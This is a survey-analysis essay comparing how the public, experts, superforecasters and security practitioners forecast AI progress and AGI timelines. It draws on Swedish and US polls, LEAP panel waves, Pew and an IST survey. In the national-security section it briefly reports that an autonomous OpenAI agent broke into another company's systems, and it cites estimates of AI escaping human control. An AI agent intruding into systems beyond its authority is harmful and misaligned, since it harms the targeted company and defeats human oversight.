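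The Swedish public looks much more sceptical. *When Will AI Transform Society* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey conducted between June and October 2024, to which 1,026 of a random sample of 4,046 adults (25.4%) replied. Only 28.4% of respondents thought AI would lead to computers or robots that could perform all types of jobs as well as humans, which the researchers treat as AGI. By contrast, 82.6% expected major medical breakthroughs, and 40.9% expected a very large rise in unemployment.

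Respondents who expected AGI then chose a period for its arrival. According to the abstract, they expected it to take more than twenty years, but only about a fifth of them chose that option in the answers that Fors Connolly and colleagues tabulate. The second column below gives the published figures, and the third recalculates them for only the respondents who expected AGI.

| When AI will do all jobs as well as humans | Everyone who answered | Only those who expect it |
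|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 4.8% | 17% |
| 6–10 years | 8.3% | 29% |
| 11–15 years | 6.7% | 24% |
| 16–20 years | 3.1% | 11% |
| More than 20 years | 5.4% | 19% |
| Never | 71.6% | – |

Among respondents who expected AGI, the median forecast was that it would arrive in 11 to 15 years, or between about 2035 and 2039. Slightly more Swedes (33.9%) expected superintelligent machines beyond human control than expected machines that could do every job. This is odd but not contradictory, since a person can imagine a machine that outwits everyone but can't do some physical jobs, such as cutting hair.

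### How one public can look both faster and slower than experts

The same Swedish answers can be reported as showing that most people think AGI will never come or that people expect it within fifteen years. The second reading leaves out everyone who said "never". The AIMS team also left out "never" answers when it calculated its medians for AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence. In AIMS's separate question about sentient AI, the Sentience Institute also counted people who thought it already existed as answering zero years. Both choices are reasonable if a reader knows about them, but they make the public seem to expect these milestones sooner. Grace's average forecast, by contrast, includes people who think the milestone will never happen.

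Poll answers also depend on how respondents define human intelligence. More than 40% of Public First's American respondents in 2024 thought that an AI would have to feel emotions to be as smart as a human, a condition that few AI researchers would include. Yet 28% thought that AI had already reached human intelligence, so others must have had a much lower standard in mind. When the question was more concrete, Americans expected less. In 2023, Public First found that only 29% thought AI would be able to make a new scientific discovery within ten years, although a majority expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s. About three years after that poll, AI settled a decades-old problem in mathematics.

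Vague terms cannot be the whole explanation, because an older survey with a careful definition also found a short timeline. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of a 2019 report on American attitudes, defined the milestone as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Respondents still gave it a 54% chance of arriving within ten years. That figure may partly reflect the form of the question. People who have no idea how likely something is often say "fifty-fifty", and pollsters record this as a 50% chance within ten years, which looks like a very fast forecast.

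In Sweden, people without a view faced the opposite pressure. They could say only that AI would or would not lead to machines that do every job, so someone who put the chance at 40% should answer that it would not. Someone who has never thought about it may well also choose "never" because it seems the safer guess. Fors Connolly and colleagues say their question resembles the one Grace's team asked researchers about occupations. On that question the researchers' average probability was 10% by 2037, while about 20% of the Swedes expected machines to do all jobs within fifteen years. The comparison is rough because a share of people is not a probability, but it gives no reason to think the Swedes expect slower progress than researchers do.

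Earlier questions in a survey may also affect later answers. AIMS respondents answered questions about the risks of AI, including human extinction, before they gave their dates, and this could have made advanced AI seem closer. No one has tested this.

Sampling affects the answers, though probably not by enough to explain the gap between two years and never. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, put the AIMS questions to two samples of Americans in late 2024. One came from the same kinds of panel as before, and the other from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid volunteers. The samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. For example, 66% of the first sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 57% of the Prolific sample. The Prolific volunteers were more educated and much more familiar with AI.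 Only 16% of them reported no experience of robots or AI, compared with 48% of the other sample. Yet fewer of them thought that sentient AI already existed (11%, compared with 17%). Differences in age, income, politics and exposure to AI explained little of the gap in attitudes, so weighting the Prolific sample on those traits would not have closed it.

If familiarity with AI makes people doubt that advanced AI is already here, a less informed public will seem to perceive faster progress on questions of this type. The Swedish data point weakly in the same direction. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence later, but the correlation was only 0.14, and self-rated knowledge was not significantly related to when people expected AGI.

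Rounding has a smaller effect. People tend to guess two, five or ten years, so the median moves in jumps. That could be why the median AIMS answer was five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence, though most people would presumably expect superintelligence to come later. Public First's results have a similar weakness, because "by the end of the 2030s" covers both people who think AI is already as smart as a human and people who expect to wait until 2039. Rounding the published percentages can move a figure by about a point, which is too little to matter here.

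Of these causes, the treatment of "never" answers and the meaning of the milestone make the most difference. Pew and the LEAP panel have both removed some of these problems by asking experts and the public identical questions.

### What people know about current AI

Most people know about AI, and many have used it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 American citizens in February and March 2026. Its report, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, states that 78% had heard at least a moderate amount about AI and 67% had used it at least a few times in the past month. Pew's February figures are lower, at 49% of adults using chatbots and 24% using them daily. Most of the difference is probably because Annenberg asked about AI in general and Pew asked about chatbots. Many people also encounter AI without seeking it out, and 60% told Pew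 that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

People with experience of AI do not necessarily understand it. Ipsos's 2025 survey found that 68% of people across 30 countries thought they had a good understanding of what AI is, but only 53% thought they knew which products use it. When Public First asked Americans a harder question in 2024, just 32% were confident that they could explain how modern AI models work. Respondents also thought that models were best at mathematics and weakest at sounding sympathetic. Dupont and colleagues called this almost the opposite of the truth, since the chatbots of the time were fluent and often got sums wrong. The respondents were probably thinking of ordinary computers, though they have since turned out to be right about mathematics.

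The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, asked Americans when AI would be able to do various things, with "already can" as one of the options. Many respondents recognised abilities that AI already had, but fewer knew about the negative ones. People with a college degree or a household income above $100,000 were more likely to have a working knowledge of AI. Such gaps in knowledge affect opinions about pace, because people who don't know that AI already has an ability will place it in the future.

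YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* found that Americans who said AI thinks better than humans outnumbered those who said it thinks worse by only 4 points. The margin was 27 points when the comparison was with a high school student and 45 points with a toddler. When a question mentions only "humans", respondents may picture a capable adult, or even the most capable people. Survey questions about "human-level" AI also leave respondents to decide which humans are meant.

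In Public First's 2024 poll, 44% of American respondents did not know that leading AI laboratories aim to create superintelligence, and only 23% thought that trying to create it was a good idea. People who did not know about this goal probably had not thought carefully about when it might be achieved.

In Change Research's February 2026 survey of 1,741 American voters, *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, 58% said AI had made their life noticeably different from a few years earlier, and 34% said it had not. A voter who has noticed no change has some reason to think progress is slow, even if AI is improving quickly in places the voter never sees.

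### AI as a political issue

Most of the public wants the government to act on AI. About eight in ten adults in AP-NORC's poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Supporters of both parties largely agreed. In Annenberg's survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Among Republicans, 53% said so, as did 43% of people who expected AI's effects to be very positive.

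Neither party has gained much public trust on AI. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither to do a good job. 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done better than Trump on eight issues. AI regulation was the least polarised, but the gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who said Harris would have done better was still 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy. Much of what people say about AI regulation is therefore probably an opinion about the president.

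These polls are weaker evidence of how much AI matters to voters when they choose a candidate. A person can call human control of AI extremely important when asked about it and still vote based on the price of groceries. Local disputes over the data centres that run AI systems are stronger evidence of AI's political weight. In Annenberg's survey, 49% of Americans opposed building new data centres in their area and 21% supported it. The Associated Press reported in October that data centres had become prominent in major races before the midterm elections. But voters who oppose a data centre may be worried about their electricity bills or the landscape and have no opinion about how fast AI is improving.

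## Panels that ask experts, forecasters and the public the same questions

Surveys of researchers and polls of the public seldom ask identical questions, so some of the apparent gap between the two groups may come from differences in wording. Two American projects avoid this problem. Since June 2025, LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same forecasting questions, mostly about how far and how fast AI will advance and spread. In 2024, the Pew Research Center asked experts and the public the same opinion questions, mostly about whether they expected AI's effects to be good.

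### How LEAP works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's design and reports its first three waves. The 339 experts who completed at least one of those waves were 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited authors, economists who study new technology, contributors to leading models and staff of think tanks. Of the roughly 4,000 people on its lists, 280 (7%) took part, and the other experts joined on the recommendation of people it had invited. Twenty of the industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

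Each wave has five or six questions, which come with background, any past figures, and rules for how the institute will settle the answer. For an event, panellists give a probability. For a quantity, such as the share of work hours in which people use AI, they usually give a median and a 25th and 75th percentile, which shows how unsure each person is. They then explain their answers in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. Experts receive about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and the public $8. The institute also awards prizes for accurate forecasts, using scoring rules that reward honest answers, and for the best explanations, which people and language models judge together.

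The experts who replied differed from those invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about advanced AI is common, made up 28% of respondents and 14% of invitees. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by raking, a standard polling method that adjusts respondents' weights to match a target on one trait at a time, such as age, and repeats the process until all the traits match. Raking made little difference. The median change in a group's forecast was zero, and the largest was 0.38 of a standard deviation.

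The public sample needs more caution. Most of its members had worked on the institute's earlier projects, some lasting several weeks, through a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. The institute invited about 2,600 of them, then recruited extra Republicans over 50 and extra people whose education ended with high school. It weighted the sample to match the US population on age, gender, race, income, education and party, but the sample still includes only people willing to spend half an hour on forecasting questions for $8.

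Murphy and colleagues checked whether careless answering could explain the public's forecasts. They had scores for 832 people on 24 earlier questions about near-term events unrelated to LEAP. The more accurate half and the less accurate half gave statistically indistinguishable forecasts about AI in half of all cases. The more accurate half predicted less progress in 28% of cases and more progress in 22%. So carelessness probably does not explain why the public differs from the experts. But the test only compared engaged people with each other, and people who would never join such a panel may think differently.

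### The gaps in the first three waves

The public expected less progress than the experts on most questions. The table gives median forecasts, except in the last row, which gives the average probability.

| Forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, 2030 | 75% | 50% |
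| AI-discovered share of sales of newly approved US drugs, 2027 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| AI-discovered share of sales of newly approved US drugs, 2040 | 25% | 15% |
| Chance that AI matters at least as much as electricity by 2040 | 63% | 43% |

In the drug forecasts, the public expected more from AI than the experts did for 2027 but much less for 2040, so a pollster who asked only about the near future would have found that the public had higher expectations.

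Murphy and colleagues counted 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly meant faster progress. The public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of them and more in 21%, and the groups were statistically indistinguishable in 9%. The 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions, with each year and percentile counted separately, so they are far from independent.

The typical gap is also smaller than the count suggests. Murphy and colleagues measure it with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a randomly chosen expert gives a faster forecast than a randomly chosen member of the American public, minus the chance of the reverse. The average was 0.16. If we ignore ties, the expert gives the faster forecast in 58% of such pairs, and the member of the public does in 42%.

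Experts also disagree widely with one another. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, but a quarter of experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave about 30% or less. The public and the superforecasters gave similar answers to the experts on this question. Across the questions that let people express uncertainty, about half the total variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

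The experts' professions explain almost none of this. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists in pairs on every forecast. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance would produce about 5%. Each group has only 60 to 120 people, so the comparisons could have missed modest differences. Still, the result is evidence against the common belief that economists are sceptical and company staff enthusiastic.

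Superforecasters' predictions were indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of cases. They predicted slower progress in 26% and faster progress in 4%. They expected driverless cars to provide 8% of ride-hailing trips by 2030, less than half the experts' figure, but thought AI-discovered drugs would make up 45% of sales in 2040, nearly double the experts' forecast.

The heads of the leading AI companies expected far more change than any of these groups. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and in May that unemployment could reach 10 to 20% within one to five years. The median expert on the panel expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% between 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. The two forecasts are not strictly comparable, since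 Amodei's was about unemployment across the whole economy.

The background figures may have lowered some forecasts. For the question on work hours, the institute told panellists that generative AI assisted about 2% of hours, but the economists who produced that estimate later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%. Panellists who multiplied up from the 2% figure would have forecast too low. All the groups saw the same figure, so this affects the level of their forecasts more than the gap between them.

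### The dispute over the progress scenarios

On one question, the public seemed to expect faster progress than the experts. The institute described three possible states of AI capability at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. In the "slow" scenario, it is a capable assistant. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, compared with 26% for the average member of the public.

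The panellists had not given probabilities, however. The question asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows that the two numbers can differ widely. Suppose a panellist believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, this person expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it does not, expects 20% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway. The share to expect is then

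$$0.23\times 0.90+0.77\times 0.20\approx 0.36$$

LEAP scores the question by squared error, so this panellist's best answer is 36%. By the same arithmetic, a panellist who had the same opinion of the panel but answered 23% would have to believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance.

Few respondents are likely to have done any of this in the middle of a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster has admitted answering as if it asked for a personal probability. The white paper itself confused the two, so many panellists probably did too. There is therefore no way to tell which question the 23% and 26% figures reflect. The public was the group least likely to follow the wording, so its apparent lead over the experts is weak evidence.

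A commenter on titotal's article raised a second complaint, that the slow scenario includes too much progress. It has robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030, while forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. Because there was no slower option, people who expected AI to stall had to choose a scenario they thought too advanced, and the label "slow" may have led others to treat that much progress as the minimum. One of the white paper's researchers replied that the question asked only for the best match, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

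The institute accepted much of the criticism, and by early December 2025 it had rewritten the passages in the white paper and the launch post to report the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". It defended the design on the grounds that a forecast of "rapid progress" cannot be scored without a judge, and a later vote of the panel supplies one. Ezra Karger, one of the panel's designers, argued that even a panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can usefully predict what the others will say. titotal agrees that questions that can be scored are needed but would also ask people directly for their own probability, because a single number mixes beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel.

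Karger also pointed out that each of the white paper's five main findings is based on several questions, and titotal agrees that the error does not overturn the findings. The error does not affect the forecasts of ride-hailing trips, work hours and test scores.

### Software tasks

LEAP's questions about benchmarks are the easiest to compare with events, and several forecasts soon became outdated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, which covers the fourth wave (November and December 2025), notes that a model reached the median expert's 2030 score on a hard coding test soon after the survey closed. The groups' forecasts were closer on physical investment. Experts expected the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, superforecasters expected 86 and the public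 expected 83, up from 36 in 2024. The public again expected the fastest change on one question, forecasting that three companies with five or fewer employees would be worth $10 billion each by the end of 2031, a year earlier than the experts and two years earlier than the superforecasters.

In the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute based questions on METR's time horizon. It asked when a model would first achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more, and how long the 80% horizon would be by the end of 2026.

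| Median forecast, wave 8 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year AI reaches eight-hour tasks at 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

The groups nearly agree about 2026 but differ by up to nine years on when the horizon will reach eight hours. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by December implies that it doubles about every seven months. At that rate it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027, more than two years before the date the experts gave. The same calculation for the public gives the end of 2027, but the public's own answer was 2037. Only the superforecasters' two answers are reasonably consistent with each other.

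Most panellists, especially the public, apparently expected the trend to slow sharply soon after 2026. Some may have doubted that METR would have tasks long enough to measure such a horizon. Others probably answered the two questions, one asking for a length and the other for a year, without checking whether their answers were consistent. These are also group medians, and an individual's two answers may have been more consistent.

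Within three weeks, one model had passed or nearly reached the median forecasts for the end of 2026. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR put the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, above the public's median and less than half an hour below the other two groups' medians.

The year-end forecasts are probably far too low, given METR's November update, which includes longer tasks. Faisal says recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If this means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, METR's curve gives an 80% horizon of roughly five to ten hours, depending on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a rough conversion, not a figure METR has published. But even the low end would exceed all three groups' forecasts for 2026, and the high end would mean that AI reached the experts' 2030 milestone more than three years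 early.

### AGI and the scale of AI's impact

In the eighth wave, superforecasters and experts both gave a median probability of 80% that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. As with the scenarios, these forecasts depend on the panel's future opinion as well as on AI, but here respondents did give a probability.

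The definition is also somewhat unclear. The institute's main text compares AI with the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote describes the milestone as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is a higher bar.

The wave also repeated a question from the summer of 2025, which gives the first direct measure of how the same people's expectations have changed. The question uses Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("of the century") and agriculture at level 9 ("of the millennium"). Panellists assigned probabilities to the levels AI might reach by 2040, and the institute calculated each person's average level.

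| Expected level by 2040 | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Over nine months, the superforecasters closed half of their gap with the experts, while their gap with the public doubled from 0.32 to 0.64. The gap between the experts and the public also grew, from 0.68 to 0.81. If these shifts are typical, expectations are rising in all three groups, but faster among the people who follow AI most closely than among the public.

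The averages don't show how much individual forecasts moved in both directions. Among participants who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The shift is clearer in the level each person thought most likely. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century". Only 264 experts and superforecasters completed both waves, and those who dropped out may have been less interested in the subject.

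Panellists still thought a technology of the century (level 8) was more likely than either of the two higher levels. On average, experts gave level 8 a 35% probability, level 9 24%, and level 10, which is the scale of the rise of humans, 11%. The superforecasters' probabilities were almost identical.

Superforecasters may still disagree with one another and with how others describe them. The fifth wave, published in February 2026, asked when AI would overtake them on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary made them sound more bullish than the full report did. The company argues that the best forecasts come from superforecasters working with AI, and has an obvious interest in that being true.

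### What each group expects fast progress to bring

The ninth and tenth waves used the disputed scenarios differently, asking what would follow if progress by 2030 were slow or rapid. Answering doesn't require guessing how the panel will vote, so titotal's main objection doesn't apply. The complaint that the slow scenario is too advanced still does, and recent progress has complicated it. The scenario combines AI that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, which recent models may already do, with household robots, which are still rare. Panellists may therefore imagine quite different worlds when asked about a "slow" 2030.

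The public thought a deadly or very costly AI-caused event much less likely than the other groups did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the ninth wave, the median probability that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. People who expect less from AI apparently also expect less harm from it.

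The ninth wave also asked whether the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the chance at 50%. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this because both models were already public.

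Experts think the speed of AI progress matters a great deal for health. In the tenth wave (June and July 2026), covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The median expert also expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years under slow progress and 95 under rapid progress. Superforecasters and the public also expected fewer deaths from the three diseases under rapid progress, but by a smaller margin. People can therefore agree with experts about how fast AI will improve and still expect it to have less effect.

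Even the experts did not expect more money and longer lives to make people much more content. They forecast that under rapid AI progress, economic growth in rich countries would reach 5% a year in 2050, more than double the recent rate. But most groups' median forecasts had people's average rating of their own lives worldwide, on a scale from 0 to 10, rising only from 5.44 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI progressed.

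### Pew's comparison of experts and the public

Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024. The experts lived in the United States and had written for or spoken at AI conferences. Murphy and colleagues note that Pew asked for opinions about the next twenty years, not verifiable forecasts. Pew's results are therefore a better guide to hopes and fears than to timelines.

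The experts were much more optimistic than the public. Some 56% of experts and 17% of the public thought that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. When asked about the growing use of AI in daily life, 47% of experts were more excited than concerned and 15% were more concerned than excited, while among the public 11% were more excited and 51% more concerned. Stanford's 2026 AI Index highlights the survey's results on jobs, where 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected AI to improve how people do their work. The gap was nearly as wide on the economy (69% against 21%) and somewhat narrower on medical care (84% against 44%).

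Such answers do not show that the public expects slow progress, because 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39% of experts. But for truck drivers, 62% of experts expected fewer jobs, compared with 33% of the public. That matches LEAP, where experts expected driverless vehicles to spread faster than the public did.

Pew's closest question to one about pace was about how far AI has already spread. Among experts, 79% thought people in the United States interact with AI several times a day or more, but only 27% of adults said they did so themselves. Some of the difference must come from software that people use but don't think of as AI, such as recommendations and spam filters. People who don't notice these will think AI has spread less than it has.

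LEAP's eighth wave also included a question about AI's overall effect on the United States over twenty years, which can be compared with Pew's results. Experts were about equally positive in both surveys (57.5% in LEAP, 56% in Pew), but LEAP's public was far more positive than Pew's (42.0% against 17%). The surveys were nearly two years apart, but timing seems unlikely to explain the public gap, because Pew's own measures of concern and excitement hardly changed in that time and the experts' answers match closely. Different answer options may account for some of the gap, since a middle or "not sure" option draws people away from both the positive and negative answers.

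Much of the rest probably comes from who is in LEAP's public sample. Volunteers willing to write out their reasons for a forecast about AI are likely to be more comfortable with it than Americans in general, and weighting does not correct for this. LEAP therefore probably understates the gap between the benefits experts expect and the smaller benefits the public expects. It is harder to say whether LEAP also misstates how fast the public expects AI to progress, because people who are familiar with AI can both like it more and be more doubtful that advanced AI is close.

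## Regulators and legislators: surveys, testimony and speeches

The evidence about how regulators and legislators see the pace of AI consists of a few small surveys and a large public record, in which most speakers were arguing for a position. Neither LEAP nor Pew set out to question serving officials.

### A survey of national security practitioners

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87% of them had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. The group included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior staff of the National Security Council. Mauro (2026) writes in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial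 Intelligence* that the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped IST develop the questions, had previously found such people very difficult to reach.

IST recruited participants through its professional contacts and then asked them to suggest others (snowball sampling). It sent 350 invitations, offering $150 for completing a questionnaire of more than 70 questions, and 111 people (32%) completed it. Sixteen of them answered in an interview, and may have given more socially acceptable answers than they would have given alone. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that the sample is not representative and may contain too many people who already regard AI as an important policy issue. The respondents' backgrounds support this, since 93% said they had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% said they worked on AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs.

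Few of the respondents regulate AI. Among those with government experience, 47% had served in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department and 17% in Congress or its support agencies. Only 9% had served in the Commerce Department, whose agencies handle AI standards and export controls on chips. The results are better evidence about people who plan for, buy and use AI in national security than about people who write rules for AI companies.

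The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the survey and was IST's partner on it. It also co-organised a forum on AGI for policymakers in the US Capitol in September 2025, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) describes. IST says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, but IST's leaders had a view before they began. They write in the foreword that they ran the survey because they were worried about a national conversation that was "breathless in industry, ponderous in government". A sponsor would probably influence a survey like this mainly through the choice of questions and invitees, and readers could not detect either from the figures.

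### When practitioners expect AGI

IST asked about "AGI-like" systems, meaning AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such systems would exist. The median year for a 50% chance was 2032, with 63% of respondents naming that year or earlier and 80% naming 2035 or earlier.

The date is about fifteen years earlier than the ones from the largest expert survey and from LEAP.

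| Group | Milestone | Median or aggregate date |
|---|---|---|
| National security practitioners, 2026 | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | 2032 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | AI beats 90% of professionals at most non-physical work, at limited cost | 2047, if it happens |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | The same | 2050, if it happens |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |

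The definitions explain some of the gap. IST's definition has no condition about cost or commercial availability, and "human-level" is an easier standard than beating nine professionals in ten. The question format probably also explains some of it. IST asked respondents to give years, and in Grace's survey, questions that did this produced much earlier dates than fixed-year questions.

Recent news might also have brought the date forward, but self-selection seems a better explanation. The people in IST's professional network who agree to spend 40 minutes on questions about advanced AI are likely to expect it soon. At the survey's launch, Mauro reports, Tkeshelashvili said it had opened right after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, and had closed just before the news that an autonomous OpenAI agent had broken into another company's systems. Several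 respondents wrote that their forecasts had shortened in recent months. But LEAP's panellists answered at about the same time as IST's first respondents, so they had seen much of the same news, and their dates were still far later.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that these dates are close to the predictions of professional forecasters. They cite a model by the AI Futures Project and a Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI, which is a lower standard than their own. The superforecasters on the LEAP panel, who expect AGI much later, would be at least as natural a comparison.

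Some respondents also had trouble with the format. Seventeen gave three years in an impossible order, such as a 90% year before the 50% year, and IST kept only their 50% year. Two more gave all three in reverse, and IST put them in order. That makes 19 people out of 111, nearly all of them professionally involved with AI policy. These answers probably don't affect the median much, but some respondents had evidently not thought much about dates before IST asked for them.

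The median date for superintelligence, which IST defined as AI that significantly surpasses people in all domains, was 2038. Twenty respondents said AI would never get from human level to superintelligence.

### Control, risk and the speed of government

The practitioners were even less certain about whether people would stay in control. Their median estimate was a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili described respondents as "very confident" that this would happen, which the median does not support.

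The survey's most quoted finding is that 61% of respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at or above the level they considered acceptable. Only 56 people gave usable answers about both the risk and their acceptable level. Of those, 45% (about 25 people) put the risk above that level, and 16% put it in the same range. One appendix heading wrongly states that most of the experts put the risk above their acceptable level, which could mislead officials who read only the headings.

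IST also asked respondents to describe, in their own words, the most significant gap in the national security community's understanding of AI. They most often said that the community underestimates the speed of progress. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote, and others described colleagues who think they have time to plan. But the question assumes that a gap exists. Nearly all the respondents work on AI policy, so their answers show what AI specialists think of their colleagues, who might give a different account. IST used language models to help sort the answers, which staff then read in full, but it gives no count for this theme.

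Many respondents made what seems almost the opposite complaint, that the government lacks technical staff, cannot test AI systems itself and therefore relies on companies' claims. Some wrote that officials overestimate what current AI can do and underestimate how hard it is to fit into military equipment. Both complaints can be true of one institution, which might be two years behind on what AI agents can do and still accept a vendor's exaggerated claims about a particular product.

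The practitioners expected rapid progress, but when asked to balance speed of development against safety, they leaned slightly towards caution. They also preferred that the government not give priority to general-purpose, highly autonomous models.

### Local officials and foreign policy experts

Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues ran two older surveys of officials much further from the subject, local policymakers in the United States. The first was in 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT, and the second was in 2023. In both years, many officials felt underprepared and poorly informed about AI. Democrats supported regulation more strongly than Republicans did, but by 2023 a majority of Republicans had also come to support it. The surveys mostly covered AI's effects and the rules it might need, and the officials had seen much weaker systems than today's. The results are now useful mainly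 as a record of how quickly one well-publicised product changed opinion.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts to predict how AI and its governance would look in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that only 5% expected domestic institutions, such as regulators and courts, to keep pace with AI development. More than 80% expected governance to be fragmented, and more than 70% thought that a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change.

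The 5% could reflect an expectation of very fast progress or a belief that institutions are slow. Legislatures took years to respond to social media, which did not depend on rapid growth in machine ability. The experts also disagreed about the technology. Some 46% thought that only a few actors would be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035, while 54% thought that dozens of states and other groups would. Brandt and Segal suggest that the first group expects progress to keep requiring ever larger models and the second expects breakthroughs that make advanced AI cheap. Despite this disagreement, almost all of the experts expect regulators to fall behind.

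### What members of Congress have said about AGI

No survey has asked every member of the US Congress when AGI will arrive, so in January 2026 an independent analyst tried to work out their views from their public statements. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for what each member had said about AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a threat to humanity, and how much they thought of AI in terms of competition with China. The exercise cost about $300.

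Claude found no substantial quotations on AI for 151 members, or about 28% of Congress. Roughly twenty members appeared to take AGI seriously. The analyst found no obvious partisan split among them, and the list has ten Republicans, ten Democrats and one independent, Senator Bernie Sanders. The members who scored highest on worry about humanity's survival were mostly Democrats. The most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to talk about AI only as a contest with China.

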